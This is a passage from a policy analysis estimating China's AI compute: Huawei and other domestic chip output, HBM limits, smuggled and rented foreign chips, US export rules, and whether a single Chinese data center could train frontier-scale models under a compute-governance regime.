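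The agreement among these three forecasts is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Epoch takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, and McGuire also uses SemiAnalysis's work. SemiAnalysis and McGuire both argue for keeping or tightening export controls, and evidence that the controls hold Huawei back supports their argument.

### The other Chinese makers

Chinese companies other than Huawei also make AI chips. Cambricon shipped about 142,000 in 2025, according to Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), and several smaller companies shipped tens of thousands or fewer. Some are growing quickly. Reuters found that Iluvatar CoreX had doubled its planned 2026 deliveries to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 chips. Cambricon's new 690 chip entered volume production in early 2026, according to a brokerage report quoted in *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价*,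 an article on the September price rises from the Chinese news site 观察者网. The chip's stated performance is about 0.7 times that of an H100, so it may be more powerful than Huawei's 950.

Epoch estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of domestic AI compute. Dividing Huawei's 880,000 H100e by 0.8 gives 1.1 million for the whole country, or 4.8% of Nvidia's output. The bloc also includes Google, Amazon and AMD, which design their own AI chips, and counting those would lower China's share.

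The other makers add less to the forecasts than you might expect from their numbers, because they need the same HBM as Huawei. On Epoch's assumptions, Huawei gets a little over two-thirds of Chinese HBM in 2028. If the other makers got as much processing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, adding their chips would raise China's output of chips with Chinese HBM by about half, from 1% of Nvidia's production to about 1.5%.

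### From 2028 to 2030

Epoch estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, while Nvidia would make nearly 100 million. Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's or less from 2026 through 2028. These figures leave out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, so they understate what China could make entirely from its own parts. The 950PR alone amounts to about 1.6% of Nvidia's output in 2026.

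Epoch also estimated that if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese makers, it would produce about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output. Epoch considers smuggling that much implausible because the memory would cost over $40 billion at $15 a gigabyte. It is even less likely at the $4,000 a stack that the Shenzhen broker quoted. HBM3E stacks hold 24 or 36 gigabytes, so the same quantity would cost roughly $300 billion to $440 billion at that price.

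Chinese HBM production is growing much faster than foreign production, and by 2028 memory accounts for a smaller part of Huawei's disadvantage. Epoch splits the gap into the amount of usable memory each company has and the performance it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei (Chinese HBM only) | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Processing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
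| Total processing power | about 200 times | about 100 times |
| Memory bandwidth per gigabyte | 0.96 times | 2.9 times |
| Total memory bandwidth | 71 times | 32 times |

Total processing power is the product of the two rows above it. Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to less than a sixth of its former size, but its lead in processing power per gigabyte more than triples, so its lead in total processing power only halves.

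Nvidia's chips are pulling ahead of Huawei's because TSMC, which makes Nvidia's, can make smaller transistors than SMIC, which makes Huawei's. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process Nvidia is about to use fits 224 million. SMIC's next process will improve on its current one by only about 20%. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance with each generation, so it will have to put more or larger dies in each package and accept more defects, and Nvidia is enlarging its packages too. Epoch expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind Nvidia through 2030, and the gap between the two companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to 17.5 times in 2027.

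Huawei could try to save memory by pairing each gigabyte with more processing power, as Nvidia may do in its next generation of chips. Huawei would then need more processor dies, and SMIC's manufacturing capacity might become the limit on chip output.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, the rate at which memory delivers data to the processor. By this measure, Huawei's output from Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth has improved more slowly than processing speed across the industry, so a chip three or four years behind lags less in bandwidth. Nvidia's B300 does 6.75 times as much arithmetic per second as Huawei's 950DT but moves data only twice as fast. Because bandwidth matters most for running finished models, a forecast in H100e is a better guide to China's capacity to train models than to its capacity to run them.

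Epoch offers only a rough calculation for 2030, based on optimistic assumptions. Epoch assumes that China would start 2 million memory wafers of all kinds a month, well above the 1.4 million some analysts expect, and would use 30% of them for HBM. That is 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, equal to 12% to 18% of Nvidia's projected output in 2028. If Nvidia doubled its output between 2028 and 2030, Huawei's output would be 6% to 9% of Nvidia's.

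That would still be a small share of world output, but between half and four-fifths of what Nvidia will make in 2026.

### Training with Chinese chips

Production figures can overstate China's position if developers can't use the chips well. Chinese developers long avoided domestic chips for training. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western chips. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware appeared in January 2024. Besides the shortage of chips, developers complained that CANN, Huawei's software for programming them, crashed often and was poorly documented.

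DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, had similar trouble when it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch reports that Huawei sent engineers to help, but they still couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

DeepSeek has had more success running finished models. It adapted V4, released in April 2026, to Huawei's chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that DeepSeek's own service runs on them. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's current generation. Cunningham calculated that this many chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's users and much of its later-stage training, in which a model mostly generates answers for other programs to score. None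 of this shows that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for V4's initial training, which takes far more arithmetic and requires all the chips to exchange results constantly.

The best evidence of large-scale training on Chinese chips comes from Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, which says it used more than 50,000 of them to train LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. The model uses only about 48 billion parameters for any one token, so training it on 35 trillion tokens would have taken about 10^25 FLOP, less than the total parameter count suggests.

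Cunningham checked whether Meituan's claim was technically possible. Meituan had said its chips had less memory than an 80-gigabyte Nvidia chip, which rules out Huawei's newer models and suggests the 910B or a similar chip. If the chips ran at 30% of their peak rate, as Huawei has reported for a smaller training run, and the cluster lost some time to failures, training would have taken about 33 days. That fits Meituan's account, but the company hasn't published the actual duration, efficiency or failure rate. The finished model is much weaker than the best models.

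If Meituan's account is accurate, Chinese chips can now complete a large training run, though inefficiently. Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of about three 950DTs when running models and eight to ten when training them. A training run the size of Kimi K3's, a much stronger Chinese model from Moonshot, would take 50,000 GB300s about five days. The same number of 950DTs would take about 49 days, or anywhere from 33 to 146 depending on how well the cluster worked.

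The final training run may also account for only a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. Cunningham therefore estimates that a whole program on K3's scale would need 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950-class chips for much of a year. Epoch expects Huawei to make 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so China could run one or two such programs if it gave them priority. DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to reserve their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

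### What could make Chinese output large

The first development to watch is a faster increase in HBM production. CXMT could reach mass production of HBM3E in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei will present its own HBM design, with twice as many data connections as the current standard, at a conference in February 2027. CXMT's yields will be more informative than that presentation, because presenting a design does not show that a company can make millions of working stacks. Three times as much memory as Epoch projects for 2028 would still raise Huawei's output only to about 3% of Nvidia's. To overturn the premise of small Chinese chip output before 2029, HBM production would have to grow far beyond current forecasts or be accompanied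 by much better processors.

Chip designs that need less memory bandwidth could have a larger effect sooner, because they would let Huawei use processor dies for which it has no HBM. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs if it had enough memory. Those chips would equal about 3.8 million H100e, over four times Huawei's expected output for 2026 and about 17% of Nvidia's. The 950PR is a first step toward such designs, and new ways of building models could make slower memory adequate for more kinds of work. But Huawei's published plans through 2029 show no further chips of this type, and Nvidia could use the same methods to ease its own memory shortage.

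This route would become more powerful if China made a larger number of advanced wafers. Tom's Hardware reports a Chinese goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within two years and 500,000 a month by 2030. The 2030 goal is more than six times what SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach in 2027. SMIC is short of capacity and also slow. A finished Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of the wafer, while comparable work at TSMC takes about three.

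Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print very fine circuits with light of a very short wavelength. American and allied controls keep them out of China, so SMIC has to expose the same layer several times with older machines, which is slow and causes defects. Epoch thinks Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030. If they arrived earlier, they would improve the performance of each chip. That would help Huawei mostly from 2028 on, when chip performance increasingly limits it, and would do little about the memory shortage before then.

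Huawei hopes to get around the lack of these machines by stacking layers of processor circuits, starting with phone chips in 2026 and reaching its AI chips in 2030. Stacking is much harder for AI chips because their dies are larger. Epoch calculates that if 70% of Huawei's phone dies work, the same rate of defects would leave 12% of the largest AI dies working, and about 1% of two-layer stacks of those dies. By 2031 Huawei aims to match the transistor density of a process that TSMC plans to have in production by 2029.

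## Compute Chinese developers have beyond what China makes

Huawei's output in 2026 is less than 4% of Nvidia's by processing power, a gap of more than 25 to one, yet most recent estimates put US compute at only seven to ten times China's. The second ratio is smaller because it counts all the chips that Chinese companies have accumulated or can use, about two-thirds of which are foreign, while the Huawei figure covers only one company's production in one year.

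### Where the chips come from

The most detailed public count is ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from April 2026. The newsletter added up chips from every source and estimated a total of about 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It compared this with Epoch AI's estimate of 20 million worldwide, which gives China about 14%.

| Source | H100e | Part of China's total | Location | What a bloc regime could reach |
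|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 463,000 | 16% | China | Future sales only |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 16% | China | Future shipments only |
| Chips of Chinese design | 904,000 | 32% | China | Foreign parts for future chips |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% | Mostly Southeast Asia | The chips themselves, through the companies that operate them |

Chinese-designed chips make up 4.5% of the world total, close to China's share of a single year's production, so years of accumulating its own chips haven't given China a larger share. Foreign chips triple that share, partly because Chinese companies still have many that they bought when the rules were looser.

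The total is uncertain, and ChinaTalk claims only that its figure is right to within a factor of ten. A second ChinaTalk article reached almost the same number by estimating the compute that China's models would need for training and use. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is 10^15 operations a second, or about one H100, so the official figure comes to roughly 1.6 million H100e. ChinaTalk's three categories of chips inside China add up to 1.8 million. The two totals are similar, though the speech may use a different numerical precision and officials may not count smuggled chips.

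### Chips bought legally

American companies sold China several generations of chips, and the US government later restricted each one. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the A100, then Nvidia's best chip, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. The first controls restricted chips that combined high processing power with fast links to other chips. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links but nearly the same processing power. Chinese companies bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before new rules stopped those sales in October 2023. An H800 counts as one H100, so the H800s alone make up a quarter of all the compute China has bought legally.

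Chinese companies had bought almost 1.5 million of the next chip, the H20, by April 2025. These add only 224,000 H100e because the H20 has fast memory but much less processing power than the H100. Running finished models is often limited by memory speed, and for that kind of work those H20s are equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s.

The Trump administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and approved sales of the much stronger H200 in December. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, issued a rule titled *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. It replaced the presumption that the government would refuse such sales with case-by-case review. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 has the same processor die as the H100 but more and better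 memory, and chips of that generation still power some of the largest American data centers. TIME reports a CNAS estimate that the rule could give Chinese companies 890,000 H200s. Their total processing power would equal that of Huawei's entire 2026 output.

It is unclear how many H200s have arrived. In April, ChinaTalk left the orders out of its count because they seemed to be "in regulatory limbo". *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, lists a rollback of H200 licenses among the steps Washington could still take, so the licenses were evidently still in force.

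The researcher Erich Grunewald had forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected licensed H200s to supply about 60% of this compute and Huawei chips made in China about 25%. The rest would come from smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally for proxies. Grunewald compared the total with a single data center campus in Abilene, Texas, which would house over 300,000 B300-equivalents for OpenAI.

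Grunewald's forecast comes to 800,000 H100e if a B300 counts as 2.5 H100e, ChinaTalk's figure for the similar B200. H200s make up 480,000 of that total, Huawei chips 200,000 and the rest 120,000. Epoch later estimated about 870,000 H100e for Huawei alone, more than four times what Grunewald expected. Smuggling also seems to have been much larger than he expected. So his forecast was probably wrong about where the chips would come from, but the total could still fall near the top of his interval even if no H200s arrived.

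A bloc regime could attach safety conditions to future chip sales, but it would have little power over chips once they were in Chinese data centers. It could not impose conditions on the 463,000 H100e that China has already bought legally.

### Smuggled chips

Smugglers concentrate on the best chips because those are the ones Chinese companies can't buy legally. ChinaTalk takes its 2024 figure for smuggled compute, about 140,000 H100e, from CNAS. For 2025 it ran a simulation that drew each uncertain quantity at random 200,000 times, and the median result was 312,000 H100e. The median had been 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. A single criminal case raised the estimate by 30%, which suggests how much it depends on what investigators happen to find.

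Newer evidence points to larger quantities. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), a December article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China total more than 1.5 gigawatts. An H100, with its share of the server, network and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, and a newer Blackwell chip draws about 2 kilowatts. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.1 million H100e if all the chips were H100s and 1.9 million if all were Blackwells, or two to four times ChinaTalk's median. Part of the difference may be chips that arrived after April.

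The public part of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as many servers from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending to China. Some mismatch is normal, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was sent, so a server that goes through Malaysia counts as trade between Taiwan and China only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to export. The figures are still suspicious because the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, about as much as a server with eight Blackwell chips.

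Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server, that would buy 27,500 servers containing 220,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100e. The calculation assumes that every server was an AI server, which is unlikely. But it leaves out routes that do not appear in these statistics, including re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues consider the largest source.

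Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones. Nvidia won't service them, and ChinaTalk says it's unclear how well other engineers can repair them in large clusters. AI Futures Project estimated in 2025 that export controls made compute around 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

A bloc regime can't inspect smuggled chips in China, but the records it needs for its own purposes would make smuggling harder. If every owner of a large number of chips had to report where they were, a reseller in Malaysia would have to explain why 5,000 were missing. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), American senators have proposed a similar measure, a bill that would have the Commerce Department track AI chips to make sure nobody diverts them.

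### Huawei chips with Taiwanese dies

Many of the chips that ChinaTalk counts as Chinese-designed contain foreign parts. Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e, from roughly 600,000 Ascend 910Bs with one processor die each and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs with two. Those chips needed about 1.9 million dies, and Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million from Taiwan's TSMC through a company that placed the orders on its behalf. SMIC made some of the dies, so the exact mix is uncertain, but TSMC's supply alone would have been enough for all the chips.

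Huawei's accumulated chips are therefore weak evidence of what China can make from its own parts. They also show that firms inside the bloc can supply an uncovered developer without knowing it. The bloc has power over such firms. In November 2026, BIS made it harder for foreign chip factories to accept orders from chip designers it had not approved, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the new rules. This would make another proxy scheme harder, but the Huawei chips already in use stay outside a bloc regime.

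### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are the largest and most uncertain source in ChinaTalk's count, at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e. The biggest item is a data center in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance. Grunewald expected the two companies' largest cluster in Southeast Asia to reach about 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. That is about 625,000 H100e, or more than 70% of Huawei's production for the year.

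Until November 2026, American law let Chinese companies rent advanced chips without a license, though they needed one to buy the same chips, even for a data center outside China. The license requirement for purchases dates from 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the different treatment of renting to a 2009 advisory opinion, reaffirmed by BIS in 2014, which held that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export. ByteDance could therefore legally use chips in Malaysia that Nvidia could not legally sell it.

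The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centers probably doesn't prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs. Only the links between chips inside the data center have to be fast. The developer just sends code and training data and collects the finished model, so an extra tenth of a second makes no difference. ChinaTalk doubts that developers can use rented chips this way, because of the delay, but a reader of the article objected and suggested that Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

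Recent events also suggest that foreign chips matter for training. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* refers to reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 was trained on restricted Blackwell chips. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that K3 had drawn attention to overseas chip rentals and that a US agency had started mapping how Chinese developers used them.

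### What a bloc regime can do about rentals

A data center operator under bloc rules knows who is paying for its chips, how many the customer has and for how long, so it can calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Ten thousand H100s running at their peak rate for sixty days can do about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a customer with that contract can't have exceeded a training threshold of 10^26 FLOP at that data center. The operator doesn't need to see the customer's code or data. If a contract were large enough for a run above the threshold, the operator could require the customer to report and test the model before continuing.

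Washington has so far restricted rentals without imposing safety duties. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the center will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the limit for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 H100s. Centers that share work over a network count together toward the limit.

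The rule makes it hard for Chinese developers to rent enough chips in one place for the training runs that a reporting regime covers, but a strict halt would need a lower limit on rented chips. At 40% of their peak rate, 750 H100s would need more than a year for a run of 10^25 FLOP, the European Union's threshold. They could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, in about 39 days.

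Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". They must also identify their end users, as ABC News notes, which would give a safety regime some of the customer records it needs. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to bring remote access into line with existing controls on shipping chips.

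Companies and banks reacted before the deadline. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centers with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended loans for related projects. BIS also put Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese companies, on its list of restricted buyers. Investigators suspect it also diverted chips to China. A chip rented to Chinese users in a Malaysian data center can later be smuggled into China, and then the operator's records no longer help.

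The rule has other gaps. Morrison Foerster mentions an exception for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users next. ByteDance's main business depends on these systems, so it matters a great deal to the company how broadly BIS applies the exception. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Export controls are poorly suited to stopping this, because the chips don't leave the country. A safety regime could cover those data centers more easily than any others, since American law applies to them directly.

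Some Chinese models run on chips that no Chinese company rents. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that American infrastructure helps those models spread. Any cloud company can offer an open-weight model to its customers, so the developer can reach users around the world without supplying the compute. A bloc regime could require companies to test such models before hosting them, which would cover the models' use inside the bloc but not their development.

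Even if a regime covered all rentals, a developer could still train a model abroad, copy its parameters to China and run it there on Huawei chips. Duties on operators work only while training is under way, so the regime has to require tests before the customer collects the finished model.

### National ratios and developer ratios

Estimates of the American compute advantage vary, partly because they measure different things. Dan Wang wrote in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has roughly seven times China's compute. IFP's December report, *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China*, puts the ratio at eight. Rhodium Group forecasts a ratio of about six for 2027 under current conditions.

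| Estimate | Period | US compute as a multiple of China's |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | 5 |
| RAND | 2025 | 6.4 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | 9 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | 7 |
| IFP | December 2026 | 8 |
| Rhodium Group | 2027 (forecast) | 6 |

The differences are too small, and the methods too varied, to show a trend. Rhodium compares chips installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, wherever it is. This comparison leaves out American companies' data centers abroad, and it counts a chip in Texas twice if a Chinese company rents it. Counting chips by owner would leave rented chips out of China's total and make the American advantage look larger.

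IFP finds that the top five American developers have ten times as much compute as the top five Chinese ones, while Parrack says a leading American developer has only 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Both can be true if one Chinese company has most of the Chinese total. Suppose the five American developers have 20 units each, for a total of 100, and the five Chinese developers have 10 units between them. If an American developer has 3.5 times as much as the Chinese leader, the leader has 5.7 units. The other four Chinese developers then share 4.3 units, about 1.1 each, so an American developer has almost 19 times as much as each of them.

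Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, or more than 20 times their average. ByteDance is probably the Chinese leader in compute, and IFP notes that renting compute overseas has helped it.

The ratio of 3.5 matters more for a bloc regime, because the best-equipped uncovered developer is the one most likely to overtake the others. But if that developer is ByteDance, it depends heavily on chips inside the bloc. If, for example, half its compute is rented, losing the rentals would raise the American advantage over it from 3.5 times to seven. The bloc may therefore be most able to constrain the Chinese developer that leaves American companies the least room for pacing.

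### How fast a stockpile shrinks

China will keep the chips it already has, but their share of the world's compute will fall quickly as the total grows. Nvidia's expected output for 2026, about 23 million H100e, is larger than the figure ChinaTalk used in April for the entire world stock. It is therefore cautious to assume that the world stock doubles each year.

The chips inside China came to about 1.8 million H100e, or 9.1% of the April total. If China added no chips, its share of the stock would halve every year. If it received a constant share of each year's new chips, its share of the stock would move toward that constant share, with the gap halving every year. A country that starts with a share s of the stock and receives a share f of new chips has a share of f + (s − f)/2^n after n years.

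| Years | China adds nothing | China gets 5% of new chips | China gets 11% of new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 1 | 4.6% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 10.8% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 5.3% | 10.9% |

The 5% column is roughly what Chinese factories alone would supply at their 2026 share of production. The 11% column adds smuggling at the rate the trade statistics suggest and all 890,000 H200s that CNAS thought the January rule could allow. Both columns use Nvidia's output as the total, which slightly overstates China's share. After three years, China's old purchases hardly matter in either column, and its share depends almost entirely on whether new foreign chips keep arriving.

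This applies only to shares. Apart from chips that wear out, the 1.8 million H100e can do as much arithmetic in 2029 as in 2026, so growth in everyone else's compute doesn't help a regime that uses a fixed training threshold.

In Rhodium's scenarios, the American compute advantage in 2027 would double from six times to twelve if Washington closed off rentals and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses. This implies that these three channels would otherwise supply about half of Chinese firms' compute. By 2030 the advantage would be 17 times if Chinese chip production grew slowly, and five times if it grew fast.

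In Rhodium's other scenario, Washington makes a deal with Beijing that lets Chinese companies rent chips through the large American cloud providers. The American advantage in compute peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to between three and five times by 2030. Chinese developers would have more compute, but more of it would be in data centers where the bloc could require reports and tests. That could suit a regime that required only reports and tests, if Chinese developers did their largest training runs there. The extra compute is a more serious problem for a limit on pace, because Chinese developers could use it to overtake American ones unless the cloud providers also limited how fast their Chinese customers could work.

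## Why a small share can still be enough for a frontier model

The third premise of the argument for a bloc regime is that a developer with a small share of the world's compute either cannot build a frontier model or builds one late. The claim that it cannot build one is doubtful, because the compute a training run needs does not depend on how much the rest of the world has. If a regime covered 90% of the roughly 20 million H100e that existed in early 2026, 2 million would remain outside it. One Chinese data center has only 4% of that remainder, which is enough for a training run above the thresholds in both European and American rules.

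### One data center in Inner Mongolia

Huawei owns a data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power its servers could use. They assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months before the building opened. By August 2026, three AI buildings were running, with an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together these chips equal about 81,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the compute of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

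Each H100e has a peak of about 10^15 operations a second, so 81,000 of them running at 40% of peak would do 3.2 × 10^19 operations a second. Over a hundred days (8.64 million seconds), that would total 2.8 × 10^26 FLOP. At 20% of peak, the total would be 1.4 × 10^26. The lower figure may be closer to the truth, given the unreliable software for Chinese chips that Blablová and Rahman describe.

The largest training run of known size is xAI's Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. Developers now disclose too little for anyone to be sure how much compute newer models used. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a 2026 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5. The table shows how long Horinger would take to do various amounts of training. The figure for Claude Opus 4, a 2025 Anthropic model, comes from Epoch AI, which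 labels it speculative.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Days at 40% of peak | Days at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement | 10^24 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 4 | 7 |
| Threshold in Biden's revoked order and California's SB 53 | 10^26 | 36 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 54 | 107 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 | 179 | 357 |
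| Mythos 5 (probable) | 1.3 × 10^27 | 464 | 929 |

Horinger could pass the European threshold within a week and the American one within two and a half months. It could match Grok 4 in six months if the chips ran well. Mythos 5 is out of reach, since the run would take at least fifteen months. Epoch AI considers runs longer than about nine months a poor use of chips, because a developer who starts later can use better hardware and methods and still finish first.

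The number of chips at the site is uncertain, but even 36,000 H100e running at 20% of peak would do 6 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days. That is below the American threshold but six times the European one.

Horinger is also growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* expects it to reach 104,000 H100e in late December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028. At that size, a run on the scale estimated for Mythos 5, among today's largest, would take just under nine months at 40% of peak. But the site will fall further behind the largest runs of its time. The LessWrong post expects those of 2028 to use about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which would take the enlarged site eleven years.

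All these figures assume that one developer has the whole site to itself, but Cottier and Bye think it actually serves many customers. Renting the whole site for a hundred days would cost about $290 million to $580 million, at a plausible market price of $1.50 to $3 per H100e per hour. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent $141 million on all its research compute in a year, so only a much richer company, or the state, could rent the site for that long.

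### The critical-mass argument

*Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough compute for at least one developer to match the Americans. Harithas compares this with nuclear deterrence, where a country needs enough weapons but doesn't need as many as its rival. When Harithas wrote, the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips. Harithas thought China could already match that, and could possibly keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000, 500,000 or even a million chips.

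The larger estimates are less convincing than the first. Harithas counts about 4.6 million AI chips in China, but 1.9 million of them are H20s and similar chips with a small fraction of an H100's processing power. The count also includes 790,000 A800s and H800s, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate. The compute inside China totals about 1.8 million H100e by ChinaTalk's figures. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would use less than 6% of that, while 500,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, at 2.5 H100e each, would use about 70%.

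Harithas accepts that the strategy of mixing smuggled, modified and domestic chips will no longer be enough if a single frontier model needs millions of chips by 2030. The nuclear comparison is misleading on this point, because the amount of material a bomb needs stays the same, whereas the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. China can therefore have enough chips for a frontier model one year and too few the next, even while its stock grows. The growth in training compute helps a regime concerned with who leads, but not one aimed at particular dangerous capabilities, each of which takes less compute to reach every year.

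### What developers use their compute for

Owning enough chips for one run doesn't make a company a frontier developer, because most of the work comes before the final run. Developers first test methods at small scale, generate training data and train models they never release. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says these experiments are essential because a developer wants to know that its methods work before it commits to a long and costly run. A large run can disappoint if the methods are weak. xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some suspect that xAI lacked its rivals' improvements in method.

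*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three developers, using the stock-market filings of two Chinese companies and an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Developer | Period | Spending on research compute | Part spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
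| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If a developer had only Horinger's compute and divided its chip time as OpenAI divided its spending, it would have 35 days a year for final runs, enough for 10^26 FLOP at 40% of peak. With MiniMax's division, it would have 82 days, enough for 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP. Both figures assume that the developer uses every chip for research. If half the chips served users, the totals would halve, and running the chips at 20% of peak instead of 40% would halve the totals again. The developer could therefore use somewhere between 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year for final runs, roughly the scale of the models Anthropic released in the first half of 2025. That is well short of the largest runs of 2026 but above the European threshold.

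Serving users takes a lot of compute. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and running finished models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 600,000. Horinger has less than 5% of OpenAI's total and 13% of SpaceXAI's. It has slightly less than OpenAI had at the end of 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4.

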